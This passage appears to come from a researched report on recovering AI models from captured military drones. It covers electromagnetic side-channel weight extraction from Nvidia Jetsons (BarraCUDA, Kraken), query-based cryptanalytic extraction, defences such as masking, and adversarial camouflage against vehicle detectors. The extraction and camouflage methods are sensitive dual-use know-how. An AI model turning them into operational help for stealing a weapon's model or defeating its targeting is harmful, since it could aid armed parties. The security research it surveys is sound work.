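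Calibration affects a different part of the weapon. To steer towards an object, the software has to convert its position in the picture into an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{u - c}{F}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the object's horizontal position in pixels, $c$ is the centre of the picture, and $F$ is the focal length of the lens, also in pixels. For an object 400 pixels from the centre, the angle is 21.8 degrees if $F$ is 1,000 and 17.7 degrees if it is 1,250. Using the wrong value would not affect recognition, but the copied software would steer about four degrees off. Calibration therefore matters for building the system into a weapon, but not for testing camouflage.

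An intact camera makes this easier, because an examiner can photograph a printed grid through it and measure $F$ without any files. If the lens is broken, another camera of the same model gives nearly the same value. Timing is harder to recover from the parts. At the V2U's cruising speed of 60 km/h, a camera frame that reaches the computer a tenth of a second late shows the ground 1.7 metres behind the drone's position. The developers may correct for such delays with a single number in the code, which an examiner who looks only at the hardware would miss.

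Slightly wrong settings can mislead an examiner more than completely wrong ones, because the mistake is obvious when the network finds nothing. If the network still finds most trucks but misses a few more than it should, the examiner may test a new camouflage net, see many misses and credit the camouflage. The real drone, with the right settings, might find the truck under it easily. To check for this, the examiner can compare the recovered system's detections with those in the drone's own logs, if the drone kept any.

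## Recovering a model from a device that still runs

If a captured drone uses both secure boot and encryption at rest, and no fault attack gets past them, an examiner cannot read the model files. An intact module still decrypts them for its own use, so the examiner can measure the chip while it runs the network, or feed it pictures and record its outputs. Researchers have used these methods to recover small networks and the first layers of larger ones. Nobody appears to have recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from a device like a Jetson.

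### Guessing a weight from a chip's emissions

A processor draws slightly more current when more of the bits it stores change, and a small coil near the chip can pick up the magnetic field this current creates. Researchers have used such side-channel measurements since the 1990s to extract secret keys from smart cards. Correlation electromagnetic analysis applies the same idea to the weights of a neural network.

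The processor can't add up all of a layer's products of inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_j$ at once, so it keeps a partial sum and updates it at each step:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

The examiner knows the input because they chose the picture, and knows $s_{j-1}$ if they have already recovered the earlier weights. They guess $w_j$, calculate the partial sum it would produce, and count the ones in its binary form. (Alternatively, they count the bits that change when the new sum replaces the old one.) They do this for many pictures and test whether the predictions rise and fall with the measured emission, using the same correlation formula that can match a camera image to a terrain photograph:

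$$\rho(w) = \frac{\sum_i (h_i(w) - \bar{h}(w))(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i(w) - \bar{h}(w))^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

$h_i(w)$ is the number of ones predicted for picture $i$ if the weight is $w$, and $t_i$ is the emission measured at that step. The examiner keeps the guess with the highest $\rho$ and moves on to the next weight.

As a toy example, suppose the examiner is considering three candidates for the first weight in the sum, $w$. The partial sum is then $w$ times the input. With a weight of 5 and an input of 3, the partial sum is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four ones.

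| Input | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if it is 5 | Ones if it is 7 | Measured emission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| **Correlation** | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.57 | |

The examiner would choose 5, but a weight of 10 would fit just as well because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. Guessing the first two weights together usually breaks such ties, because adding the same second product to $5x$ and to $10x$ changes different bits.

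Real measurements contain far more noise, and a real weight has many more candidates. There are 256 if the network stores the weight in one byte, and about 35,000 for a two-byte weight between −5 and 5. With $n$ measurements, known as traces, a wrong guess typically reaches a correlation of around $1/\sqrt{n}$ by chance. For 20 million traces that is about 0.0002, and the highest correlation among 35,000 wrong guesses may be four times as large. The examiner needs enough traces for the correct weight's correlation to stand out from those of the wrong guesses.

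### From microcontrollers to Jetsons

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues were the first to recover both the architecture and the weights of a network this way, in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. They targeted two microcontrollers, running at 20 and 84 MHz, that carry out one operation after another, so each multiplication has its own place in the trace.

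A Jetson's graphics processor runs hundreds of calculations in parallel at several hundred megahertz, and their emissions overlap. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) still extracted weights from two Jetson modules, the Nano and the newer Orin Nano. Their paper, *BarraCUDA*, appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025.

The team assumed that the attacker knows the architecture. It first practised on an identical module loaded with weights it had chosen, which showed where to hold the probe and when each partial sum appears in the trace. It also examined the compiled code, because TensorRT sets the order in which the processor adds the products. Then it ran the target network on random pictures and analysed the traces. The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, a common image classifier, with random weights instead of trained ones.

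On the Jetson Nano, which stored each weight in two bytes, the team extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. This took up to 20 million traces, ten days of measuring and a day or two to align the traces in time. The first version of the paper gave 15 million traces, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, still repeats that figure. On the Orin Nano, which stored each weight in one byte, the team extracted 316 parameters from the first layer. This took up to 3 million traces, a day of measuring and a day of alignment.

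The team could not recover the second layer of the model on the Orin Nano because the processor adds four products in one step in that layer. An attacker therefore has to guess four one-byte weights together, which gives $2^{32}$, or about four billion, combinations. If the attacker can choose pictures that make three of the four inputs zero, only 256 candidates remain, but the team had not established whether this works in deeper layers.

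Calculating the correlations also takes time. At the team's rate of six minutes per two-byte weight, one graphics card would need 40 days for 9,564 parameters and more than 36 years for the 3.2 million weights of the racing drone's YOLOv8n. A thousand cards could process the YOLOv8n weights in two weeks. Horvath and colleagues concluded that they lacked the computing resources to extract a full model but that a state would have enough.

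*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, needed far fewer traces. They attacked the Tensor Cores of an Orin Nano, the matrix-multiplication units that larger networks normally use. Their prediction included all the multiplications that use the same weight at the same moment, instead of just one. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network, with 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average. When they combined three such moments, they could recover one of the weights with about 10,000 traces. However, they had to choose the inputs, and they still describe recovering all layers as a challenge.

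The same team also picked up traces of a language model's weights from a desktop graphics card a metre away, through glass. To recover one weight, they had to assume they already knew the seven before it. Someone who has the drone doesn't need to take measurements from a distance.

### Recovering only the architecture

These attacks on Jetsons start from a known architecture. If the drone's files are encrypted, the examiner has to recover the architecture too, which is much easier because each type and size of layer leaves a characteristic pattern in the trace. In *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021) recovered the number of layers and neurons and the activation functions (the non-linear step $f$) from a Jetson Nano with only dozens of traces. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) recovered a network's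 architecture from a graphics card's power cable with a three-dollar sensor.

Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay did something similar in *AI Attacks AI* with NVDLA, a neural network circuit that Nvidia builds into its Jetson Xavier modules. They identified the layer settings of a small network with over 95% accuracy, though they ran the circuit on a programmable chip rather than a Xavier.

The most complete result is *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), an attack on the Edge TPU, Google's chip for running networks in small devices. The researchers recorded the chip's emissions while it ran an unknown network, then ran test layers of their own on the same chip until one produced a matching pattern. A layer has 5,530 possible settings, and trying them took about three hours, so a network of 28 layers takes three and a half days and their largest, with 242 layers, about a month. Across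 18 real networks, they got 99.91% of the settings right. In one of their few errors, they counted 963 neurons in a layer that had 965.

TPUXtract doesn't recover any weights. TPUXtract notes that the earlier microcontroller attack didn't recover biases or several settings of convolutional layers.

| Attack | Device | Architecture | Weights | Traces or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Two microcontrollers | Recovered, except some settings | Recovered for small networks | Not compared here |
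| Chmielewski and Weissbart | Jetson Nano | Layers, neurons, activation functions | None | Dozens of traces |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | Assumed known | 9,564 parameters, two layers | Up to 20 million traces, 10 days |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | Assumed known | 316 parameters, one layer | Up to 3 million traces, 1 day |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | Assumed known | 288 weights, one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average |
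| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Recovered, 99.91% of settings | None | About 3 hours per layer |

For many drones, recovering the model's architecture would add little, because developers often use a public one such as YOLO. The examiner would mainly learn which public network to start from.

### Why deeper layers are harder

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which three members of the BarraCUDA team co-wrote, shows that the team was too optimistic in expecting deeper layers to need no more traces than the first ones. The paper simulated the attack on trained networks and gave the attacker the exact number of changed bits at every step, without noise. Even under these ideal conditions, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer network exactly. Fewer than ten traces were enough to recover the key of AES, the US government's standard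 cipher.

Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. Two-byte decimal numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If the partial sum has reached 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so two weights that produce these products look identical in the trace. Such collisions become more common as the processor adds more products, because the sum tends to grow.

The data also vary less in the deeper layers, because a network reduces a picture to a few features and many of the numbers it passes on are zero. As a result, two candidate weights predict nearly the same emissions for every picture. Ordinary photographs work better than the random pictures that earlier attacks used, because they activate more of a trained network.

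An approximate copy is often enough for an enemy, and it is much easier to get. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 traces gave a copy of the eight-layer network that classified pictures as accurately as the original. An 11-layer network needed 20,000 traces. Even 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network, and that calculation cost more than $5,000. The 11-layer and 21-layer networks have about 10 and 11 million weights respectively, so the difference comes mostly from depth. A YOLO detector is deeper still, with dozens of layers.

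Noise also makes the attack much harder. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in the BarraCUDA measurements by reproducing that experiment in simulation. When they simulated the attack on random weights and supplied the correct earlier values at each step, it got 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second exactly right. They then used a trained network and let the attack rely on its own earlier results, as a real attacker would have to. With 12 million traces, it got 34% right in the first layer and less than 2% in the second.

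The BarraCUDA figures therefore show that a Jetson's emissions reveal weights, but they can't be scaled up to a whole trained network. Better measurements will help, as Kraken demonstrated, but Qaiss and colleagues think full recovery needs new techniques. They tested only decimal weights. Many small devices use whole-number weights, which may be easier to recover because they avoid the rounding problem. Recovery of single weights is also becoming more precise. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes the exact recovery of a four-byte weight, although the attack targets the first weight of the first layer.

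Even a few recovered layers are useful, because the examiner can keep them fixed and train the rest of the model on their own pictures. In tests by Qaiss and colleagues, this took substantially less training data than training a model from scratch, and each extra recovered layer reduced the amount further.

### Learning from the answers

The other approach treats the captured computer as a black box and trains a surrogate model on its outputs. Companies that offer AI over the internet can limit how many queries a customer makes, but nobody can impose such a limit on a captured drone. At the 48 frames a second that Project SCOUT reached on an Orin NX, processing 50,000 images would take about 17 minutes.

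A surrogate is reliable only for the kinds of pictures the examiner tried. If its training pictures include no snow, it may treat a snow-covered truck quite differently from the original model. Its accuracy also depends on what the drone outputs. A list of boxes with confidence scores contains far more information than a single class, and a locked drone may output neither. In a design with separate computers, like the search-and-rescue drone with its Raspberry Pi and Pixhawk, the examiner could record the traffic on the cable between them, but might find only commands to turn left or right.

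Under stricter conditions, an examiner can calculate the weights from the answers. Cryptanalysts developed these attacks for networks that use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A single neuron then gives

$$y = \max(0,\ wx + b)$$

Suppose inputs of 3 and 4 give answers of 3 and 6. The answer rises by 3 when the input rises by 1, so $w = 3$. The line reaches zero at $x = 2$, so $b = -6$. The neuron switches on at that point, which creates a kink in the graph. A network of many neurons has many kinks, and finding them lets the attacker set up equations for the weights, layer by layer.

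In work presented at the Crypto conference in 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov recovered a 100,000-parameter network trained to read handwritten digits, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. A network with 4,000 parameters took about 370,000 queries. Larger networks had been blocked by the step of working out the sign of each neuron. In 2024 another team completed that step in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. At 48 frames a second, three million queries would take about 17 hours, so the number of queries is not the main obstacle.

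Those attacks need the network's exact numerical output. Researchers have since turned to the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the final class, such as "truck". *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports extracting a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a method whose effort should grow only moderately with the network's size.

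*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this. A neuron that is almost always switched on hardly ever produces a kink, and one such neuron can stop the attack. Finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder with depth. Work on the other restrictions continues. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address attackers who don't know the architecture, and the second covers convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

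The networks in drones differ from these targets in ways that hinder the attacks. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the established attacks rely on high-precision numbers, typically eight bytes each, and on small or simple networks, so they don't work on larger image networks with two-byte numbers. YOLOv8 normally uses a smooth activation function, which has no kinks. A camera also delivers brightness in whole numbers, often with only 256 possible values, so an examiner working through the camera connection can't adjust an input finely enough to locate a kink precisely.

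Combining the two approaches may work better than using either alone. Qaiss and colleagues describe a 2026 attack by Benoît Coqueret and others that uses electromagnetic measurements to detect whether neurons are on or off, then calculates the weights from those states. Distinguishing two states demands less of the measurement than reading each weight directly.

### What a wreck allows

All these experiments used a complete, working board on a laboratory bench. After a crash, an examiner may have to repair the power supply or move the processor and memory to another board, and a cracked processor rules out the attack. Even a working computer may not start its neural network until it receives a launch signal, a satellite fix or a reply from the flight controller, which the examiner has to imitate without being able to read the program. Tamper sensors, if the drone has any, could erase the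 keys first.

Controlling the inputs is harder in side-channel analysis than in training a surrogate. To train a surrogate, an examiner can put a screen in front of the camera. Correlation analysis requires the exact numbers that enter the first layer, and filming a screen adds noise and distortion. The examiner could instead send digital images through the camera connection, but would then need to know how the software crops, scales and normalises them. Those settings are part of the sensor configuration, which is in the encrypted files.

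The laboratory teams also controlled the software. Kurian and colleagues loaded their own test layers onto the target device and had it signal the start of each calculation. Secure boot would prevent this on a locked weapon. An examiner who practices on an identical module still has to guess which version of TensorRT the developers used and how TensorRT arranged the calculation.

By the Ukrainian estimate, Russia can modify a drone in two or three months. Measuring takes only ten days, but the whole process of repair, practice, measurement and calculation might take longer than those months. A military laboratory would need a good reason to start it, such as a network that stays in service for years.

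Chmielewski and Weissbart note that reading the firmware may be easier than measuring emissions. The AES result suggests that, for an examiner with a probe and a working board, the key that unlocks the drive is probably a better target than the weights, because it is short and also decrypts everything else on the drive. The simulation left out noise and any protection that Nvidia built in, so it doesn't show that the key can be extracted from an Orin. But it does suggest that extracting millions of weights one by one is a last resort.

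A surrogate is therefore the realistic goal for most locked drones. It needs far less equipment, tolerates an imperfect setup, and shows whether the drone recognises the troops' own vehicles, which is what matters most to them.

### Hiding the calculation

When the BarraCUDA team reported its findings, Nvidia advised users to prevent physical access to the device, but that advice doesn't help once a weapon has come down on enemy ground. Metal shielding blocks measurement from a distance, but someone who has the device can remove the shielding.

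A developer can instead add noise by running unrelated calculations while the model runs. Kurian and colleagues also suggest inserting dummy operations at random places so that an attacker can't tell where one layer ends and the next begins. Each dummy operation takes processing time and battery power from the real task.

Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications for every picture. If a partial sum can appear at any of $N$ moments, its average correlation with the emission at one of them falls to about $1/N$, and the number of traces needed grows with $N^2$. With ten possible moments, an attack that took 300,000 traces would take 30 million, or about ten days at the rate BarraCUDA reached on the Orin Nano. The attacker can recover part of the loss by adding up the emissions from all ten moments. Random order is also awkward for a graphics processor, which gets much of its speed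 from working through memory in a fixed pattern. Developers who use TensorRT can't easily change the order.

Masking splits each input into two random-looking parts. The software picks a new random number $r$ for every calculation and uses

$$Wx = W(x - r) + Wr$$

The result is the same apart from rounding, but the attacker doesn't know $r$ and can't predict either partial sum. More advanced attacks combine measurements of both parts, though they need more traces. Horvath and colleagues warn that masking slows the network, which may be unacceptable in a system that must react in real time. Masking doubles the number of multiplications, and the non-linear steps need extra work because they can't be split this way. A detector running at 48 frames a second would drop to 24 at best, and a drone flying at the V2U's 60 km/h would cover 70 centimetres between frames instead of 35.

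## What an enemy gains from a recovered model

An enemy who has read a captured drone's computer can use the contents to fool other drones of the same type, predict what they will do, copy their abilities, or prove what their makers built them for. These uses depend on different parts of the wreck.

| Use | Chip | Code and mission data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling the recognition | Limits how large the network can be | Architecture, classes, thresholds | Allow exact calculation and testing of patterns |
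| Predicting behaviour | Little help | Most of what an enemy needs | How reliably the drone recognises each kind of object |
| Copying the capability | Shows which module to buy | Needed | Needed, though a compiled file that runs will do |
| Proving what the weapon was for | Shows only what it could do | The best evidence | Show what the network can tell apart |

For much of this, an examiner can use a locked computer that still runs instead of the weights, by feeding it pictures and recording its answers. The weights are most useful for fooling a drone, which is also the subject of most published experiments.

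### How far a change in the picture moves the score

Consider a very simple recogniser that multiplies each of 10,000 brightness values by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by at most $e$. If $d_i$ is the change to input $i$, the score shifts by

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i d_i$$

An attacker who knows the weights darkens every input with a positive weight and brightens every input with a negative one. All 10,000 changes then lower the score, for a total drop of $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times e = 100e$.

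An attacker with a surrogate model has to guess the signs. If 60% of the guesses are right, 6,000 changes push the score down and 4,000 push it up, for a net drop of $2{,}000 \times 0.01 \times e = 20e$. Random changes almost cancel out and typically shift the score by only $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times e = e$, in either direction.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, $e$ is 0.05 and a truck scores 2. The usual formula for converting a score $s$ into a confidence, $1/(1+\exp(-s))$, gives 0.88. The attacker with the weights lowers the score to −3 and the confidence to 0.05. Using the surrogate lowers the confidence to 0.73, and random changes leave it at about 0.88. Only the attacker with the weights would get the confidence below 0.06, the threshold Project SCOUT's developers chose.

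An attack designed with the surrogate could match the effect of one designed with full knowledge of the model if its changes were five times as large. Laboratory attacks often have to stay invisible to people, but an army can make obvious changes, such as painting a dark truck white. However, paint changes only the part of the picture that the truck occupies. If that part is 500 of the 10,000 inputs and the paint changes each by 0.5, the attack designed with full knowledge shifts the score by 2.5 and the one designed with the surrogate shifts it by 0.5.

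In real networks, unlike in this example, a neuron that is switched off passes nothing on, so the same pixel can raise the score in one frame and lower it in the next. Someone with the weights can recalculate the signs for every frame, but the paint on a truck stays the same, so the pattern has to be a compromise between many angles and distances. This reduces the advantage of knowing the weights.

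A surrogate's 4,000 guesses also don't go wrong independently, because networks trained on similar pictures often rely on similar features, such as wheels or the outline of a cab. A pattern that spoils those features for one network may spoil them for another. A random pattern can also do far more harm than the formula suggests, because a large sheet of paper covers the parts of the vehicle that the network uses.

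### Printed patterns on cars seen from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns against YOLOv3, an older network of the YOLO family, after training it to find cars in overhead pictures. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Their software started with a patch and repeatedly changed its colours to make this quantity as small as possible:

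$$L = \max(S) + 0.01\,N + 2.5\,T$$

$S$ is the network's confidence that a box contains an object. $N$ is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and $T$ is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which makes the patch smoother. Smoothing matters even in tests on a computer. In one series, patches made without it cut the confidence by 33%, moderately smooth ones by about 80%, and very smooth ones by 47%.

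The table gives the detector's mean average precision, a score that combines how many cars it finds with how many false alarms it raises. Without a patch, the score was 56%.

| Position of the patch | Calculated from the weights | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 6% | 20% |
| Strips on three sides of the car | 7% | 27% |
| Strips on two sides | 11% | 40% |

On the roof, the calculated pattern achieved 50 points and a random one achieved 36. Having the weights made a much larger difference to the other measure that Woo and Lee report, the fall in confidence. On the roof, confidence fell by 73% with the calculated pattern and 29% with a random one. With three strips, it fell by 86% and 21%. The more relevant measure depends on how the drone uses the confidence. A drone that attacks the best-scoring object in view may ignore a car whose confidence has fallen by 73% if an unprotected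 one is nearby.

The outdoor tests used paper patches, with a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car roof. Cameras filmed the cars from a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at about 60 metres. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so these measurements are probably older than the computer tests.

In the side street, the roof patch cut the confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, with one car at about 25% when parked and 34% when moving. The strips had cut the confidence most in the computer tests but did worse outdoors, where they left 43% and 75%. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint spoil a pattern on the ground, whereas one on the roof moves with the car. In the car park, the confidence fell to 21% in shade but only to 51% and 75% in sun.

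Even the best of these patterns might not hide a car. If the normal confidence is 0.9, a fall to 20% of that leaves 0.18, which is three times Project SCOUT's threshold. An enemy who has read the drone's code knows the threshold and can tell whether a pattern lowers confidence below it.

Distance affects the pattern as well as the detector. An object of width $w$ at distance $D$ covers about $Fw/D$ pixels, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. With $F = 1{,}000$, the roof sheet is 20 pixels wide from 60 metres and 4 pixels wide from 300, too few for any fine detail. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that detectors get worse with distance, but camouflage doesn't necessarily get better, because its texture disappears too. Fog and rain also obscure the pattern, according to the paper. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated weather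 made the calculated patches only slightly less effective. It also lowered the detector's score for unpatched cars from 56% to 34%, so bad weather alone was fairly good protection.

### Patterns made on one network and tried on another

Woo and Lee used a single detector. An enemy without the weights needs a pattern that transfers, meaning it works on a network other than the one used to make it.

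*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested this on ordinary photographs and on LINZ, a set of aerial photographs of New Zealand. The researchers made their patterns with two networks, Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, and tried them on detectors they hadn't used. Average precision fell by at least 47.1%, and accuracy in deciding whether a picture contained a vehicle fell by at least 54.5%. They also projected patterns onto small model vehicles and photographed them with a phone, and the detector's confidence clearly fell. But that test targeted Faster R-CNN, one of the networks used to make the patterns, so it isn't evidence that a pattern transfers to other detectors in the physical world.

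The 2025 study of gradient calibration tested its patterns on several families of detector and found that success varied notably between them. Its method outperformed earlier methods against a known network and in most tests against unknown networks. An enemy who relies on a pattern transferring to an unknown network can't be sure in advance that it will work against a particular drone.

Designing a pattern against several networks at once reduces this risk, because the pattern can't rely on the quirks of one. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes this approach. Its camouflage, designed for an SUV, still worked on a sports car and a minibus, which would matter to an army with dozens of vehicle types. The researchers also covered a 1:18 scale model with printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances. The effect was weaker than in simulation. They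 think this was mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues in which patches transferred between detectors both on screen and in print.

A transferred pattern that halves a detector's precision does better than the linear example suggests, since the surrogate in that example achieved a fifth of the full effect. But the two figures measure different things, and these studies don't directly compare the same printed pattern, filmed from the air, with and without knowledge of the weights.

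They also mostly test patterns made on one network design against another, while a drone maker is more likely to retrain the same design on new pictures. The old and new versions should be more alike than two unrelated networks, so a pattern made from recovered weights would probably work after an ordinary update at least as well as these patterns worked on a different network. It may not work if the maker has trained the new version on the pattern itself.

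### Whether the weights are worth the trouble

Photographs published by 1 June 2026 show Russian military trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over their dark green paint, including on the wheels. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares the patterns to the dazzle paint of First World War ships. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines.

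An army can paint stripes on its trucks to confuse vision models without having recovered one. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the network's training pictures. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab, calls the underlying weakness brittleness, meaning that vision models often depend on very specific features. Russia began laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers in 2023, and Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed that this makes it hard for many vision models to recognise an aircraft. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases as decoys.

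These examples support the view that weights matter less than one might assume. Many drones use a public network design, and their developers often start from public weights, so an enemy who does the same may already have a good surrogate. Woo and Lee's random patch also supports this view, because an army that can get much of the protection from paint alone has little reason to spend months recovering weights from a damaged circuit board.

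The army doesn't know whether its paint works, and paint that fails is worse than none. Newdick notes that the paint may not affect infrared cameras, that the stripes are conspicuous to a human operator, and that Ukraine could train a drone to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield has such a pattern. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) adds that the paint's effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on how the drone combines daylight and thermal images.

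Finding out in the field is expensive. Suppose drones destroy an unpainted truck on 20% of its trips and good paint would reduce this to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of trips needed with each kind of truck is roughly

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.16 + 0.09}{0.01} \approx 196$$

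The army would lose about 60 trucks in the trial, and Ukraine would see the paint throughout. Humphreys expects any one design to work only for a short time, because the other side can retrain its network on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, and the painters then have to start again.

With the weights, the army can run this trial in private. It can render a truck in a hundred paint schemes, from every angle and in every season, and use only the best one on real trucks. It can also test cheaper protection, for example by finding out how much of a truck a tarpaulin has to cover before the drone misses it. A surrogate allows the same tests, but a scheme that works on the surrogate may fail on the drone.

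An enemy gets much of this advantage from having a copy that runs, and being able to read its weights adds less. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes vehicle camouflage that researchers made without access to a detector's weights. In one method, they trained a second network to predict how the detector would score a painted vehicle, then searched for the paint that gave the lowest predicted score. An enemy could collect the scores needed to train such a network by running a sealed drone computer on a bench.

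The weights make the search faster. For a pattern with 10,000 adjustable values, someone with the weights can calculate the effect of every value in one pass through the network and back. Someone with a sealed computer could change the values one at a time, which takes about three and a half minutes at 48 pictures a second. A thousand rounds of improvement would take about two and a half days. An army can wait that long, and cleverer methods could shorten the search.

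Weights are therefore most useful to an enemy who has no working computer or who needs near certainty. Paint that fools half the drones helps an ordinary supply truck. The crew of an air-defence radar, which every drone on the front may be looking for, will want better odds and has more reason to make the effort to get them.

### Knowing where the drone will go and what it will look for

To predict a drone's behaviour, an enemy mostly needs its code and mission data. For example, Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone design centre, described the Hornet drone's flight in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* ("The myth of 'smart AI' in the Hornet drone dispelled") in October 2026. By his account, the drone has its starting point, direction and flight distance, but not its coordinates. When it reaches the right road, he says, it turns along it, following a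 stored route, and only then switches on its recognition to look for the types of object in its database.

If this is right, Russia can protect its trucks without knowing any of the model's weights. It can put radars and guns where a drone is likely to join a road, and keep parked trucks away from roads that drones search. Kuzyakin may have worked out the behaviour from wreckage, from watching the drones in flight, or from software he had already read. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, disputed part of this account, telling RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes.

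A defender who knows a drone's target classes knows what to hide or imitate. If the drone searches for propane tanks, as the Ukrainian officials said of the Molniya, a city can screen its tanks, move some of them and set up cheap imitations away from people. The next drone may have a different target list, since the crew may be able to change it before launch by editing a line of text. But the crew can choose only from the classes the network was trained to recognise, and adding another means retraining it. The network's full set of classes therefore stays useful to the defender for longer than the list for one flight.

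Terrain images show where the drone can navigate. If the images cover only a strip of land, the drone has to approach along it. Suppose a city has a perimeter of 60 kilometres and each gun team covers two kilometres. The city would need 30 teams to defend the whole perimeter, but only three to cover a strip six kilometres wide.

Altering the ground to deceive the matching is much harder. If a share $f$ of the view changes to something unrelated with similar contrast, the correlation at the true position falls from 1 to about $1 - f$. Covering a tenth of the ground leaves it at about 0.9, while a wrong position gives a value near 0. A defender would have to change most of what the camera sees, perhaps with smoke, and keep it changed until the drone had gone off course.

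### Copying the capability

Copying needs more than the other uses do, because the finder must get the network, the code around it and the sensor configuration to work together. The network can stay in compiled form. The Hornet is a polystyrene drone with a reported price of $6,000, so an enemy would learn little from its airframe.

Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator, said that reading the Hornet's software would let Russia copy American technology, according to a Lenta.ru report of 6 December 2026. But a network from a Ukrainian drone recognises Russian vehicles, so Russia would have to retrain it on Ukrainian ones, except where both armies use the same Soviet-designed types. Retraining would need less data than training from scratch, but it would still need some, and the weights don't include the pictures that the Hornet's developers collected.

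Russia also has its own recognition networks, so its engineers may learn more from the code, for example from how it matches detections of the same truck in successive frames. In Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) ("The sleep of reason"), Kuzyakin says his team is interested in the American developers' mistakes as well as their achievements. A country or armed group that has no such network could gain much more from a working copy, but the copy won't include the improvements its original owner keeps making after the capture.

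### Proving what a weapon was built to do

A weapon's code is the best evidence of what the weapon was for. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), a story about the Molniya, centres on the drone's readable recognition code.

An enemy with the weights could also test whether the network distinguishes its intended targets from other objects. The headline of Sputnik Brasil's *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026) says that the Hornet confuses trucks with buses. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state, which accuses Ukraine of attacking civilian transport, and the article's only support is Kuzyakin's statement that the drone can make mistakes with similar objects. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that developers who train a network on military buses wouldn't want it to put school buses in the same class. Anyone with the weights could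 measure both kinds of error on pictures of buses and publish the rates.

Outsiders would still have to trust the side that holds the device, which could have added or altered files. The owner's digital signature on the software may help the accuser. If it matches the key in other drones of the same type, including some held by third parties, the finder can't easily have forged it. Unprotected files, like those Ukrainian officials described in the Molniya, are the easiest both to read and to dispute.

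### Whether anyone has defeated a fleet this way

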